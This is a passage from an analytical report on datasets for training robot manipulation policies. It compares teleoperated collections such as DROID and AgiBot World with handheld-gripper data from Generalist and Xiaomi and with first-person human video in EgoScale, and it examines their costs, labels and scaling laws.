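That comes to 19 hours of data per robot and 7 hours per collector in a year. At 20 minutes a session, 350 hours took more than 1,000 sessions, each with its own move, camera set-up and list of tasks. The collectors accepted this slow pace to get more varied data, which cover 564 scenes in 52 buildings, against about 300 scenes in the much larger Open X-Embodiment collection. Khazatsky and colleagues counted a scene as new only if the robot had a substantially different workspace, which reduced the 2,080 scene numbers in their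 logs to 564.

They then tested whether the data improve a policy on six tasks, from closing a waffle maker to cooking lentils. For each task they recorded 50 to 150 demonstrations and trained three policies, one on these demonstrations alone and the other two on an even mixture of the demonstrations and either DROID or Open X-Embodiment. Each policy made ten attempts at the familiar version of each task and ten at an altered version, for instance with extra objects on the table. The policy trained with DROID had a success rate 22 percentage points higher than the next best policy on the familiar versions and 17 points higher on the altered ones.

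Each average comes from 60 attempts, so the standard error of such a difference is up to 9 points, which makes the first gain fairly reliable and the second less so. All the tests used the DROID robot, which favours data collected on the same robot. Every policy also had demonstrations of the task itself, so DROID did not replace those. When the researchers put extra objects inside the desk drawer, all the policies failed.

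Another experiment supports the emphasis on variety. Khazatsky and colleagues compared a policy trained with 7,362 recordings from 20 scenes to one trained with 7,362 recordings drawn at random from the whole collection. The second policy did better on altered versions of the tasks.

These experiments all tested policies. Researchers later tested more directly whether a model can learn cause and effect from the data, by training a dynamics model, V-JEPA 2, on DROID recordings. The DROID robot configuration has also become a common reference platform. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a benchmark that tests policies on real robots at several sites, includes it among its four types of robot.

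### What pooling different robots gains and loses

Since no laboratory can record much alone, researchers have combined their data. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) merged 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million trajectories from 22 types of robot, including single arms, two-armed robots and four-legged robots.

They trained policies on data from nine of the robot arms and ran 3,600 trials on six robots. Laboratories with little data gained most. On four of five small datasets, a policy trained on the pooled data beat the one built by the dataset's creators, and its average success rate across all five was 50% higher. On Google's robot, which already had plenty of data, the same pooled policy succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 92% for a policy trained on that robot's data alone. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the lower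 rate to the model's small size, 35 million parameters. A model with 55 billion parameters, also trained on images and text from the web, reached 91%.

Skills also transferred from one robot to another. The researchers tested Google's robot on tasks that appeared only in recordings of a different arm, the WidowX. The large model succeeded in 27% of attempts when trained without the pooled data and 76% when trained with it. When they removed the main WidowX dataset from the pool, success fell to 43%, which is good evidence that much of the gain came from the WidowX data. Pooling did not help the large model with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, where it scored 61% with the pooled data and 62% without.

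O'Neill and colleagues converted all actions to seven end-effector numbers, which lost some of the action labels' meaning. They did not align the coordinate frames, and they let the numbers stand for positions, changes in position or speeds, depending on what each laboratory had recorded. The same seven numbers can therefore produce very different motions on different robots. A model can partly infer the convention from the appearance of the robot and the room. But if two laboratories use the same arm with different conventions, the images may not show which one applies, and a dynamics model would then tend to average two different effects.

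*AgiBot World Colosseo* describes a dataset collected with about 100 robots of a single design. Policies pre-trained on it scored an average of 0.77 out of 1 on familiar set-ups and 0.67 on altered ones, against 0.47 and 0.38 for policies pre-trained on Open X-Embodiment. Policies pre-trained on only 236 hours of AgiBot World also did better than those pre-trained on roughly 2,000 hours of Open X-Embodiment's pooled data. The tests used AgiBot's own robot and tasks from its own collection, so the results reflect the match between data and robot at least as much as the quality of the recordings.

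### The data-collection centres

AgiBot, a humanoid company in Shanghai, made its recordings in a 4,000-square-metre building with mock homes, shops, factories, restaurants and offices. RoboMIND comes from a similar place, the training centre of the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics. RoboMIND's second version combines six types of two-armed robot, which operators control with small replica arms, a headset or a motion-capture suit, depending on the robot.

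BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026) contains recordings from real homes in Southeast Asia rather than a data-collection centre. Operators steered a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, through chores such as restocking a fridge and hanging keys on a hook. The recordings are much longer than those in the other collections. The episode count in the table comes from a data vendor's listing, Claru's *In-The-Wild Humanoid Dataset*.

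| Collection | Types of robot | Trajectories | Hours | Average length (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 1 | 76,000 | 350 | 17 |
| Open X-Embodiment | 22 | 1.4 million | about 2,000 | 5 |
| AgiBot World | 1 | 1.0 million | 2,976 | 11 |
| RoboMIND 2.0 | 6 | 310,000 | over 1,000 | 12 |
| HIW500 | 1 | over 23,000 | over 500 | 78 |

*AgiBot World Colosseo* reports that its trajectories typically last about 30 seconds. This does not match the average trajectory length for AgiBot World, so either the hours or the trajectories must have been counted differently.

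The published AgiBot World dataset amounts to about 30 hours per robot. Gulf Today (2025) reports that 200 people operate the roughly 100 robots at the Shanghai site, which makes about 15 hours per operator. The site evidently records more than the dataset contains. According to The Japan Times, it runs 17 hours a day, which fits two shifts with one operator per robot. If every robot ran throughout, the site would log 1,700 robot-hours a day and pass the published total in less than two days.

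KrASIA's *Inside Agibot’s Shanghai center, robots learn to master tasks in human-like ways* reports an output of 30,000 to 50,000 "data points" a day. If each is one trajectory of 11 to 30 seconds, the site records roughly 90 to 420 hours a day. Only 5% to 25% of the robots' working time would then become data, with the rest going to resets, failed attempts, changes of task and idle time.

The Beijing centre has more than 150 robots and has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside clients, according to its director (Zhang, 2026, *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*). That is about 200 hours per robot over an unspecified period, and far more data than the centre has published.

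Operators' wages set a minimum cost for the data. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla offered up to $48 an hour to operators who collect data for its Optimus humanoid. At that rate, an hour of data would cost $48 in wages if an operator could record without a break, and about $200 to $1,000 at the yields estimated for Shanghai. These figures exclude robots, inspectors and floor space. The $200 to $1,000 range combines a top American wage with a Chinese yield, so it is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

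Public money covers some of the other costs in China. Gulf Today reports that the Shanghai authorities gave AgiBot its premises rent-free. In Beijing, Shijingshan district provided the venue and funding for a centre, while a company supplied the equipment and staff, according to the Beijing government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan* (2025).

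Zhang cites an estimate by the brokerage GF Securities that practical models need at least 10 million hours of interaction data, of which the world has less than 5%. This estimate should be treated with as much caution as Goldberg's 100,000 years, but it gives a sense of scale. At $48 an hour, wages for 10 million hours would come to $480 million even with no wasted time. China had more than 70 training centres operating by the end of June 2026. If each delivered 30,000 hours a year, they would need nearly five years to collect 10 million hours. Centres can speed this up only by adding robots and people or by wasting less of their time.

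### The case for teleoperation and the objections

The main argument for teleoperation, despite these costs, is that the data match the robot. Potter points out that the robot can make the recorded movements, because it has already made them. The commands come from its own control system, and the friction, the weight of the objects and the slips are real. Data from a human hand would have to be converted into robot movements, and simulated contact is only as accurate as the simulator.

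Teleoperation is much slower than working by hand, however. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026), two people controlled a Unitree G1 with a headset and a foot controller. Carrying a tool took about 72 seconds, compared with 4 seconds by hand, and a painting task took 149 seconds, compared with 47. The operator who had used such headsets before was faster at both tasks. The robot's motors also overheated in long sessions. Slow recordings still show real causes and effects, but mostly at low speeds. Inspectors of the RoboMIND 2.0 dataset flag unusually fast movements as faults.

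The control device can also restrict the robot's movements. AgiBot's headset controllers allow only a few preset gestures with the robot's five-fingered hand, so the company uses motion capture when a task needs the fingers to move separately.

Touch is largely missing from the data, and operators largely work without it too. Only about 12,000 of RoboMIND 2.0's 310,000 trajectories include touch-sensor readings. Hou and colleagues found that policies given such readings did better at fine manipulation.

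Another objection is that the centres throw away recordings of mistakes. Hou and colleagues list twelve faults for which inspectors discard, correct or re-record a trajectory. These include trying a grasp twice, bumping the object before grasping it, accidentally pushing something nearby, and releasing an object so that it tips over. *RoboMIND* (2024) also removed failures from its dataset but later released 5,000 of them separately, including one in which a gripper opens too soon and drops a carrot.

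The filtering makes sense for a policy, which learns to copy whatever is in its training data. AgiBot's engineers noticed that a trained robot paused for a long time before it moved, and traced this to idle moments in the recordings. On a table-wiping task, policies trained on 528 checked recordings had a completion score 0.18 higher than policies trained on 482 unchecked ones. The checked set was slightly larger by the counts in *AgiBot World Colosseo*, although the paper presents the result as a success for a smaller dataset.

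A dynamics model can also learn from failed attempts, because a dropped carrot still shows what happens when a gripper opens. The 16,000 failures in DROID are therefore valuable for training one, although DROID's makers left them out of their own policy training. About 1% of AgiBot World consists of recordings in which the operator made a mistake and recovered.

AgiBot has since begun to collect failures on purpose. AGIBOT (2026) announced a release of 11,430 trajectories in which some of the robots act on their own. It includes 1,369 failed attempts, and others in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong. The company says it did this because successful demonstrations do not show where a policy breaks down or how it can recover.

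## Handheld grippers: Generalist's half a million hours

Teleoperation ties up a robot for every hour of data. Researchers can avoid this by having a person do the job holding only the robot's gripper, while sensors record where it moves and how far it opens. That record serves as the action label. The robotics company Generalist has gathered more than half a million hours of data in roughly this way, about 57 years of continuous recording.

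### How a handheld gripper produces an action label

Many current devices follow a design that Chi, Xu and colleagues described in *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), usually shortened to UMI. It is a 3D-printed, two-fingered gripper with a trigger and a GoPro camera, and it weighs 780 grams. The gripper's parts cost $73, and the camera and its accessories cost $298. The robot later gets the same fingers and the same camera, so it sees almost the same picture as the one in the training data. A recording works like this:

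1. The person moves the gripper slowly around the workspace for about a minute, and software builds a map of the place from the video.
2. The person does the task. For every frame, software works out the gripper's position and rotation on the map. It combines the picture with readings from the camera's motion sensors, which bridge short gaps when the picture blurs.
3. Markers on the fingers show how far apart they are.
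4. Software rewrites the path as a series of positions relative to where the gripper is now.

For a push on a cup, the label might be "1 cm left after 0.1 seconds, 2 cm left after 0.2 seconds, fingers 6 cm apart throughout". A teleoperated robot's end-effector action contains the same quantities, but here they describe only the gripper. A gripper moving along a given path affects the cup in nearly the same way whichever arm holds it, so the recordings can be used for any arm that can move the gripper along that path.

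Relative positions matter because a handheld gripper has no fixed base to measure from. Chi and colleagues compared three kinds of label on a task in which a robot sets an espresso cup on a saucer with the handle turned to the left. With positions measured from the gripper's current position, the robot succeeded in all 20 attempts. With each position measured from the one before, which lets small errors add up, it succeeded in 16. With positions measured from the robot's base, it succeeded in only 5, probably because the map and the base did not line up exactly.

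Timing needs similar care. Images and movements are synchronized in a UMI recording, but a robot can take hundreds of milliseconds to receive an image or carry out a command. Chi and colleagues measured these delays and sent commands early to compensate. Without this correction, success at tossing objects into bins fell from 87.5% to 57.5%.

In a 15-minute test on the cup task, an operator collected demonstrations more than three times as fast with the handheld gripper as with a desktop teleoperation device, and about half as fast as with a bare hand. Nobody managed a successful toss by teleoperation. Three people then recorded 1,400 cup demonstrations in 30 homes, offices, restaurants and outdoor places within 12 person-hours, or one every 31 seconds. A policy trained on them succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts in two places it had never seen. A policy trained only on laboratory recordings failed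 every time, but its training set was also about a fifth of the size, so the failures could be due to less variety, less data or both.

### What the label leaves out

Handheld recordings contain no motor commands, so their labels are measured movements, which, like a robot's measured positions, don't show how hard the person pushed. Grip force does affect the recording, because UMI's soft fingers bend when the person squeezes and the markers then show a smaller gap. UMI's tracking also differed from a motion-capture system's by 6.1 mm and 3.5 degrees on average, which matters little for picking up a cup but a good deal for inserting a plug.

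People can also make movements that a particular robot cannot. *RUMI* (2026), which presents a handheld device matched to a common industrial gripper, calls this a weakness of collecting data without a robot, because it is hard to tell whether a robot could carry out a recorded movement. Chi and colleagues removed movements beyond the robot's reach once they knew where the robot would stand. When they moved the cup policy to a different arm, it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, and both failures happened because a joint reached its limit.

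The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, accepts this gap and the loss of dexterity compared with bare hands because people still work at nearly their natural pace and feel the forces on the tool. Its researchers want the handheld device and the robot's gripper to have identical movements and sensors.

### Generalist's devices and the GEN-0 power law

Pete Florence and Andy Zeng of Google DeepMind and Andrew Barry of Boston Dynamics founded Generalist in 2024, according to *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese report on the company (Li Yuan, 2026). Zeng had already co-written a 2020 study of robots that learned to grasp from handheld demonstrations, and Chi and colleagues thank both Zeng and Florence for discussions about UMI. Generalist calls its own devices "data hands". According to Forbes, as quoted in the newsletter FutureParty, the devices strap to the wrists, turn a person's hands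 into pincers and collect "visual and sensory data".

In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* introduced a policy trained on 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The dataset was about 90 times the size of the published AgiBot World collection and was growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. Ding Yan of the Chinese company Lumos Robotics, whom Li Yuan cites, estimated that a competitor would need four to six months to build the devices, then about 1,000 people for most of a year to match the dataset.

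Training had two stages. In pretraining, the model learned from the broad collection. In post-training, it learned from a smaller set of recordings of particular tasks. Generalist then measured next-action error, the squared difference between the action the model predicts and the one the person actually took, on recordings kept out of training. The error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

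L is the error on a given task after post-training, and D is the number of trajectories in pretraining. D_c and α are constants fitted to the measurements. D_c is the amount of data at which the formula gives an error of 1, and α determines how quickly the error falls as D grows. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α), however large the dataset already is. The values of α in the table are illustrative.

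| α | Change in error when the data double | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −7% | 1,024 times as much |
| 0.2 | −13% | 32 times as much |
| 0.3 | −19% | 10 times as much |

This regularity lets the company estimate how much data it would need to reach a given error, and it has used the formula to predict the error on clothes handling after a billion trajectories. Such extrapolation can't hold indefinitely, because the predicted error approaches zero as the data grow, while some error must remain because different people act differently in the same scene. Other papers have found similarly regular curves, including *EgoScale* (2026), which used recordings of human hands.

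Only large models benefited fully from the data. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, an effect that Generalist calls ossification. A model with 6 billion learned more from the data, and one with 7 billion did better still.

Models with lower error also controlled robots better. In blind comparisons, models with more pretraining succeeded more often after post-training on 5.6 hours of task data. Different people had collected the pretraining and task data in different places, so the robots were not simply repeating pretraining recordings. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, required more than 550 hours of task data as well as the full pretraining set.

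### GEN-1 and one hour of robot data

GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with more than 500,000 hours of pretraining data. Growth of 10,000 hours a week from November would give slightly less than that, so the figure fits the company's remark that collection was speeding up. Generalist used no robot data in pretraining. GEN-1 then learned each task, and the robot's body along with it, from about one hour of robot data. The comparison covers three tasks:

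| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns show the effect of pretraining most clearly, since the model without it was otherwise a version of GEN-0. The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret. Generalist nearly doubled the data, but it also changed the training algorithms, added learning from the robot's own experience and altered how the model runs on the robot. It describes GEN-1 as a system rather than just a set of model weights. We can therefore learn little about the effect of data alone from the jump from 64% to 99%. The company also acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

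GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0. Generalist attributes the speedup partly to the data hands, because people wearing them work faster than teleoperators. Friction and momentum matter more at higher speeds, so recordings of fast work capture more of their effects.

### Learning from one demonstration

Generalist tried to do without task-specific training in its August 2026 model, GEN-1.5, which had been pretraining for more than eight months. A person performs a task once with handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds. The recording goes into the model's 30-second memory, and the robot then attempts the task with no change to the model's parameters. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks, such as opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet.

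Success rose to 83% after ten gradient steps on five minutes of data per task. These steps changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%. Generalist concludes that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and that the new data slightly reorganised that knowledge.

The researchers adjusted the model using five minutes of demonstrations in which people swept a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a banana instead, the robot swept with it. When given a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl, which nobody had done in the demonstrations. This bears directly on cause and effect, because a model that only repeated movements would have swept with the dustpan too. Generalist searched the written descriptions of 1.9 million pretraining scenes and found nothing that closely resembled the scooping. However, such a search can miss a similar movement that was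 described differently, and the company gives no success rate for the dustpan.

Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, similarly told Li Yuan's readers that, in general, how well one demonstration works depends on how close the task is to the pretraining data. He also suspects that the model recovers from mistakes because people in the recordings fumble, adjust and try again. If so, the data-collection centres that discard these moments are losing useful data. Li Yuan notes that every important figure comes from Generalist, which has not published GEN-1.5's data total or enough detail for anyone to reproduce the model. Generalist describes the tasks as simple and short, and says skills learned from one demonstration are more brittle than those learned through further training.

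### Xiaomi's 100,000 hours

The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi has published a fuller account of a similar approach. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from UMI devices. According to Xiaomi (2026), these cover more than 1,700 scenarios, from homes to industrial sites. Post-training used about 10,000 hours, of which 7,200 came from Xiaomi's own robots and the rest from UMI devices and public collections, including DROID.

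To measure the effect of scale, the researchers pretrained versions of the model on different fractions of about 20,000 hours of data. They gave each version the same post-training and tested it on four tidying tasks, in rooms and with objects it had not seen.

| Pretraining data | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours added 27 points, and the next 17,500 added 22. Returns are falling, though the last doubling still added 6 points. The robot data included the tasks, so the test shows that handheld recordings help a robot cope with new surroundings. The researchers stopped at 20,000 hours, citing a limited computing budget, so the value of the other 80,000 hours is unmeasured.

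Guo and colleagues also tested the final model on four tasks absent from Xiaomi's robot data, such as refilling a printer. With fewer than 10 hours of demonstrations per task on average, it succeeded in 75% of 40 attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence. That gap is too large to be explained by noise in 40 attempts. Four times as much task data raised Xiaomi's score to 85% and π0.5's to 53%. Xiaomi's score on the printer task fell from 70% to 60%, however, which shows how uncertain results from ten attempts per task are.

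### Is robotics "no longer limited by data"?

The heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data" in the GEN-0 announcement is hard to accept as it stands, given Generalist's own results. The company's power law has no point at which more data stops helping, and its best robots needed a hundred times as much task data as the 5.6-hour versions. In the GEN-1.5 announcement, the company says it does not yet see where the benefit of pretraining levels off.

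Guo and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Adding data improved their model's action predictions more than making it larger did, and they call data volume "the primary bottleneck". But Xiaomi's smallest model had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 20,000 hours of data, so it may not have reached the ceiling that Generalist found for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on far more.

The claim makes more sense if it is about whether data collection can keep pace with training. Generalist's computers can process 6.85 years of recordings a day, or about 60,000 hours, so they could get through the whole GEN-0 collection in four and a half days. Xiaomi had five times as many hours as it had the computing power to use in its scaling tests. For both companies, computing power has become a constraint alongside data. Everyone else is still short of data, because Generalist's recordings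 are private and, as Potter points out, no good public stock of robot data compares with the stock of text.

Generalist also argues that quality and diversity matter more than volume. As evidence, it pretrained models on eight datasets from three suppliers. Some datasets covered specific tasks, some covered whatever people happened to do, and others fell in between. It then post-trained every model on the same ten sets of long tasks. On the tasks that tested dexterity, pretraining on the worst dataset gave an error about 4.6% higher than pretraining on the best. If α were 0.1, it would take 57% more data to make up that difference, since 1.046^(1/0.1) ≈ 1.57.

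That would be a substantial gain from better data, but the evidence does not fully support the claim. The comparison does not list the size of each dataset, so it cannot show how quality trades off against quantity. Which data were best also depended on the measure. Combining two datasets from one supplier produced a higher prediction error than either alone, but it kept the model's proposed actions closer to the range of actions people had taken. Generalist thinks such a model may be a better starting point for learning by trial and error.

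*HiFi-UMI* (2026) offers better evidence for the value of diversity. It reports pretraining on 4,000 hours of handheld data and testing on ten separately collected tasks. Error fell on every family of tasks, but at rates that depended on which kinds of interaction the pretraining data contained. This suggests that more hours of wiping may do little to help with inserting plugs.

### Targets of a million hours

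Companies have nevertheless begun to compete on hours of data. 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026) reports that the Chinese start-up Riemann Dynamics trained its first model on 232,000 hours and wants to collect a million by the end of 2026. The article cites an estimate that the world has about 500,000 hours of high-quality interaction data. Generalist alone reports more than that, so the estimate must exclude private collections or use a stricter standard of quality.

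虎嗅's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026) reports a discussion in which robot builders and data suppliers questioned the target. Peng Pai, who leads world-model work at the street-cleaning company COWAROBOT, said that nobody can verify or refute the claim that a million hours will produce a general robot. He said many such numbers, like the 100,000-year estimate, are converted from the token counts of language models. He considered 100 km on an empty road nearly useless as training data, but said a single plastic bag at a busy market could reveal that two sensors disagree about a soft obstacle.

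Zheng Yujing of the data company coScene guessed that policies for handling objects need at least 100,000 to a million hours of data. Lian He of the simulation company Lightwheel pointed out that a skilled collector who works eight to ten hours typically produces usable video for only a third to a half of that time. Similar losses occur with handheld recordings, so a million usable hours would take two to three million hours of work.

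Peng's rule is to stop collecting data for a given use when new data cost more than they are worth. The rule is sensible for a company with one product, but applying it requires a trial with the actual robot. If companies published success rates at several data sizes, as Xiaomi did, outsiders could judge a million-hour collection far better than they can from the total number of hours.

### Predicting actions and predicting consequences

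The tests at Generalist and Xiaomi measure how well policies act. Next-action error measures how closely a model copies people, which can be a poor guide to whether it has learned the effects of actions. In the example of the television timer, a model could predict the viewer's presses perfectly even if the remote were dead. A model can also get a high error for a good action, such as pushing the cup from the right when the person pushed it equally effectively from the left.

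Task success is a better test of cause and effect, because the robot's action has to work. But it tests only the action the robot chose. A planner can't use a policy to predict what a harder push would have done.

Xiaomi's pretraining addresses the question somewhat more directly. A vision-language model described how the grippers and objects changed in each short clip, and the policy learned to produce the movement that matched the description. It therefore learned which movements accompany a given result, the reverse of a dynamics model, which predicts the result of a movement.

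Handheld recordings could also train a dynamics model, since they capture each movement and the images before and after it. Having the camera on the gripper helps, because each movement shifts the whole view and so stands out from changes in the background. The harder problem is that warehouse workers rarely do anything unsuited to the scene, except by accident, whereas DROID's operators did tasks that software picked at random.

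Generalist (2026) explains why the company does not call its models world models. Members of its team have published on world models since 2023, before the company existed, and it combines ideas from that work with other methods. But it thinks researchers should choose a goal before a technique, and its goal is to perform unfamiliar tasks well with less and less task-specific data. Generalist also expects the shortage of robot data to pass. Other developers start from models trained on text and images. Generalist calls this a "crutch" for the shortage, and it trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch.

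This is a reasonable position for a company whose product is a model that controls robots, and the dustpan example suggests that a policy can learn something about the consequences of its actions. But the example doesn't provide a way to check that knowledge before the robot moves. Li Yuan observes that Generalist has not disclosed a separate part of the model that predicts the future.

NVIDIA's GR00T 2, announced in November 2026, generates future images together with the robot's actions, according to 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*. Handheld grippers supplied only 10,000 of the model's roughly 436,000 hours of pretraining data, while first-person human video supplied 403,000. The grippers were still useful for teaching particular tasks. One robot arm assembled a toy truck in 60% of attempts after learning the task only from handheld demonstrations, although it also needed general recordings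 of its own movements.

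## Human hand movements as action labels: EgoScale

People record first-person video, which supplied most of GR00T 2's pretraining hours, by wearing a camera on their heads and working with their bare hands instead of a gripper. Software estimates their hand movements from the images, and these estimates serve as the action labels. In *EgoScale*, published in February 2026, NVIDIA used 20,854 hours of video to test how much a robot can learn from such labels.

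### From head-camera video to joint angles

The cameras record 30 frames a second. Software turns the frames into labels as follows:

1. It follows fixed points in the room from one frame to the next and works out how the camera moved. Roboticists call this technique SLAM, short for simultaneous localisation and mapping.
2. It finds 21 keypoints on each hand, including the wrist, and estimates the position and rotation of each one relative to the camera.
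3. It combines these results to find where the wrist is in the room, then expresses this as a movement from where the wrist was at the start of the current stretch of motion.
4. It retargets the fingers to the joint angles of a robot hand.

In symbols, let Tₜ be the camera's pose (its position and rotation) in the room at time t, and Hₜ the wrist's pose relative to the camera. Then:

Wₜ = Tₜ × Hₜ and ΔWₜ = W₀⁻¹ × Wₜ

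The first formula gives the wrist's pose in the room, and the second measures it from the starting pose W₀. Suppose a person pushes a cup 2 cm to the left while their head drifts 3 cm to the right. Relative to the camera, the hand has moved 5 cm to the left. Correcting for the camera's 3 cm movement recovers the 2 cm push. A robot arm can make the same relative movement, so human and robot recordings share this part of the label.

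The fingers are harder because human and robot hands differ in size and joints. EgoScale uses the Sharpa hand, which has 22 joints. For each frame, a program searches for the 22 joint angles that bring the robot hand closest to the human one without exceeding any joint's range. A human pinch should remain a pinch on the robot hand, even though its fingers have different proportions. The program starts each search from the previous frame's answer and smooths the angles to reduce jitter. Each hand's label has 28 degrees of freedom, six for the wrist and 22 for the fingers, compared with seven for a handheld gripper.

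### Where the estimates go wrong

The hands often leave the camera's view. Yuan Yuguang, founder of the data supplier Maxinsights, says in TMTPost's *对话Maxinsights* that his company began with GoPro cameras and found that people's heads swing around while they work. It then built a headset with six cameras that together cover 270 degrees, and its newer model has four cameras.

Even when the hands are in view, the object they hold may hide the fingertips, so the software has to estimate their position just when contact matters most. Tracking the camera is also difficult, because geometry alone can't give absolute distance from a single camera, and it gives no depth information if the wearer only turns their head on the spot. In *HumanNet*, which describes a million-hour collection made largely from web video, Deng and Zhou (2026) therefore track the camera only in clips with a steady enough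 picture and enough change of viewpoint.

Deng and Zhou call a clip "robot-ready" if the retargeting error stays below 15 mm and more than 60% of its frames are valid. For comparison, UMI's handheld gripper had an average tracking error of 6.1 mm. An error of 15 mm is tolerable when pushing a cup, but it is about half the width of a bottle cap.

EgoScale acknowledges that its labels are noisy and relies on the quantity and variety of video to compensate. This helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out over many recordings, but not with systematic ones. If the software always judged a hidden grip to be slightly too open, for example, more video would reinforce the mistake. EgoScale also adds 829 hours of more accurate recordings, about 4% of the total, from *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used Apple's Vision Pro headset to track the wearer's hands and fingers during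 recording.

### Four hours of robot data

*EgoScale* describes a policy trained in three stages. The first uses the human video, which covers 9,869 scenes, including homes, flower shops and electronics repair shops. The policy learns to predict the labelled hand movements from the images and a written instruction.

The second stage connects these movements to a real robot, a Galaxea R1 Pro with two Sharpa hands. People performed each of 344 tabletop tasks about 30 times, and the teleoperated robot performed each about five times. This produced 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. The people wore the same gloves and wrist trackers that operators use to steer the robot, and the cameras had the same viewpoints. In the third stage, the model learned particular tasks from teleoperated demonstrations, 100 for most tasks and 20 for rolling up a shirt.

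The five test tasks were rolling a shirt, drawing one card from a deck and sorting it, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps, and transferring liquid with a syringe. Each attempt received a completion score from 0 to 1, with credit for partial progress. Pretraining on human data raised the average score by more than 55% compared with training from scratch. It also did better on most tasks than using the 54 hours of matched data alone, and combining the two gave the best results.

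They then gave the robot one demonstration of each of two new tasks. It succeeded 88% of the time at folding a shirt and 55% at unscrewing water bottles. Models that skipped either the human pretraining or the matched data failed. But training also used 100 human demonstrations for the shirt and 100 for each of three bottles, recorded with the matched set-up. The matched data also included folding a towel. The result therefore shows that human demonstrations can replace nearly all of the robot demonstrations for a new task, not that a robot can learn a task from one example.

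### The scaling law and its units

EgoScale tested how the amount of video affects performance by pretraining models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of it, then training each model directly on the robot tasks, without the matched data. The average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. Each average comes from about 100 attempts, so a rise this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

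They also measured how well each model predicted hand movements in 2,000 recordings kept out of training. The mean squared error followed this formula almost exactly:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln D

*EgoScale* defines D as the number of hours, which must be a slip. A squared error can't be negative, but with D in hours the formula reaches zero at about 3,000 hours and gives −0.006 at 20,000. Rounding of the two constants is too small to explain this. The formula makes sense if D counts thousands of hours:

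| Hours of video | D | ln D | Error given by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.0240 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.0219 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.0198 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.0171 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 3.00 | 0.0150 |

Each doubling of the data lowers the error by 0.003 × ln 2, or about 0.0021. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours therefore cuts the error by 9%, and going from 10,000 to 20,000 cuts it by 12%. In Generalist's power law, by contrast, each doubling cuts the error by the same percentage.

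Five measurements are too few to show which formula is right. A power law drawn through the first and last rows of the table, with an exponent of about 0.16, stays within 3% of the logarithmic formula over the whole range. At a million hours, the logarithmic formula predicts an error of 0.003 and the power law predicts 0.008. The logarithmic formula reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so it must break down before then. The robot's gains must slow down too, because its score rose by about 0.095 per doubling, and three more doublings at that rate would bring it to the maximum of 1.

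The error is also a limited measure because, for ordinary video, the "correct" movements are estimates by the tracking software. A model can therefore lower its error partly by learning the software's consistent mistakes. The robot scores are stronger evidence, and the researchers found that the two measures were correlated.

Dyna Robotics (2026) has since extended the range fiftyfold with DYNA-2, a model pretrained entirely on first-person human video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports overall scores of 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% for versions pretrained on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million hours, each of which was then given some robot data for 14 tasks. The last tenfold increase added about half as many points as the one before, although Dyna describes the improvement as smooth and without plateaus. The robot never turned a key in a lockbox at 100,000 hours but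 scored 90% on this at a million. If that was one of the 14 tasks and all counted equally, it alone contributed more than 6 of the last 8 points.

### What the larger collections label

The newer collections differ most in how they obtain hand labels. Some use extra equipment to measure the hands. *World In Your Hands* (2025) presents recordings from factories, supermarkets, hotels and restaurants, made with a wearable kit that tracks movement to within centimetres. *Xperience-10M* adds motion capture of the whole body, depth images and sound.

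*EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues) combines recordings by 2,087 people from universities and companies. The universities use Meta's Project Aria glasses, the companies use their own headsets, and anyone else can contribute with an iPhone on a head strap. Software converts all the recordings to one format, with 21 keypoints per hand and the position and rotation of the head. The project emphasises tasks that a two-armed robot could do, and its collectors ask people to keep their hands in view.

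Deng and Zhou instead search video platforms for keywords, add existing datasets and some recordings of their own, and use software to estimate hand and body movements afterwards. Their collection includes video filmed by bystanders as well as by the people doing the work. They warn that the estimates introduce errors and that even a very large collection can be biased toward certain places, occupations and routines.

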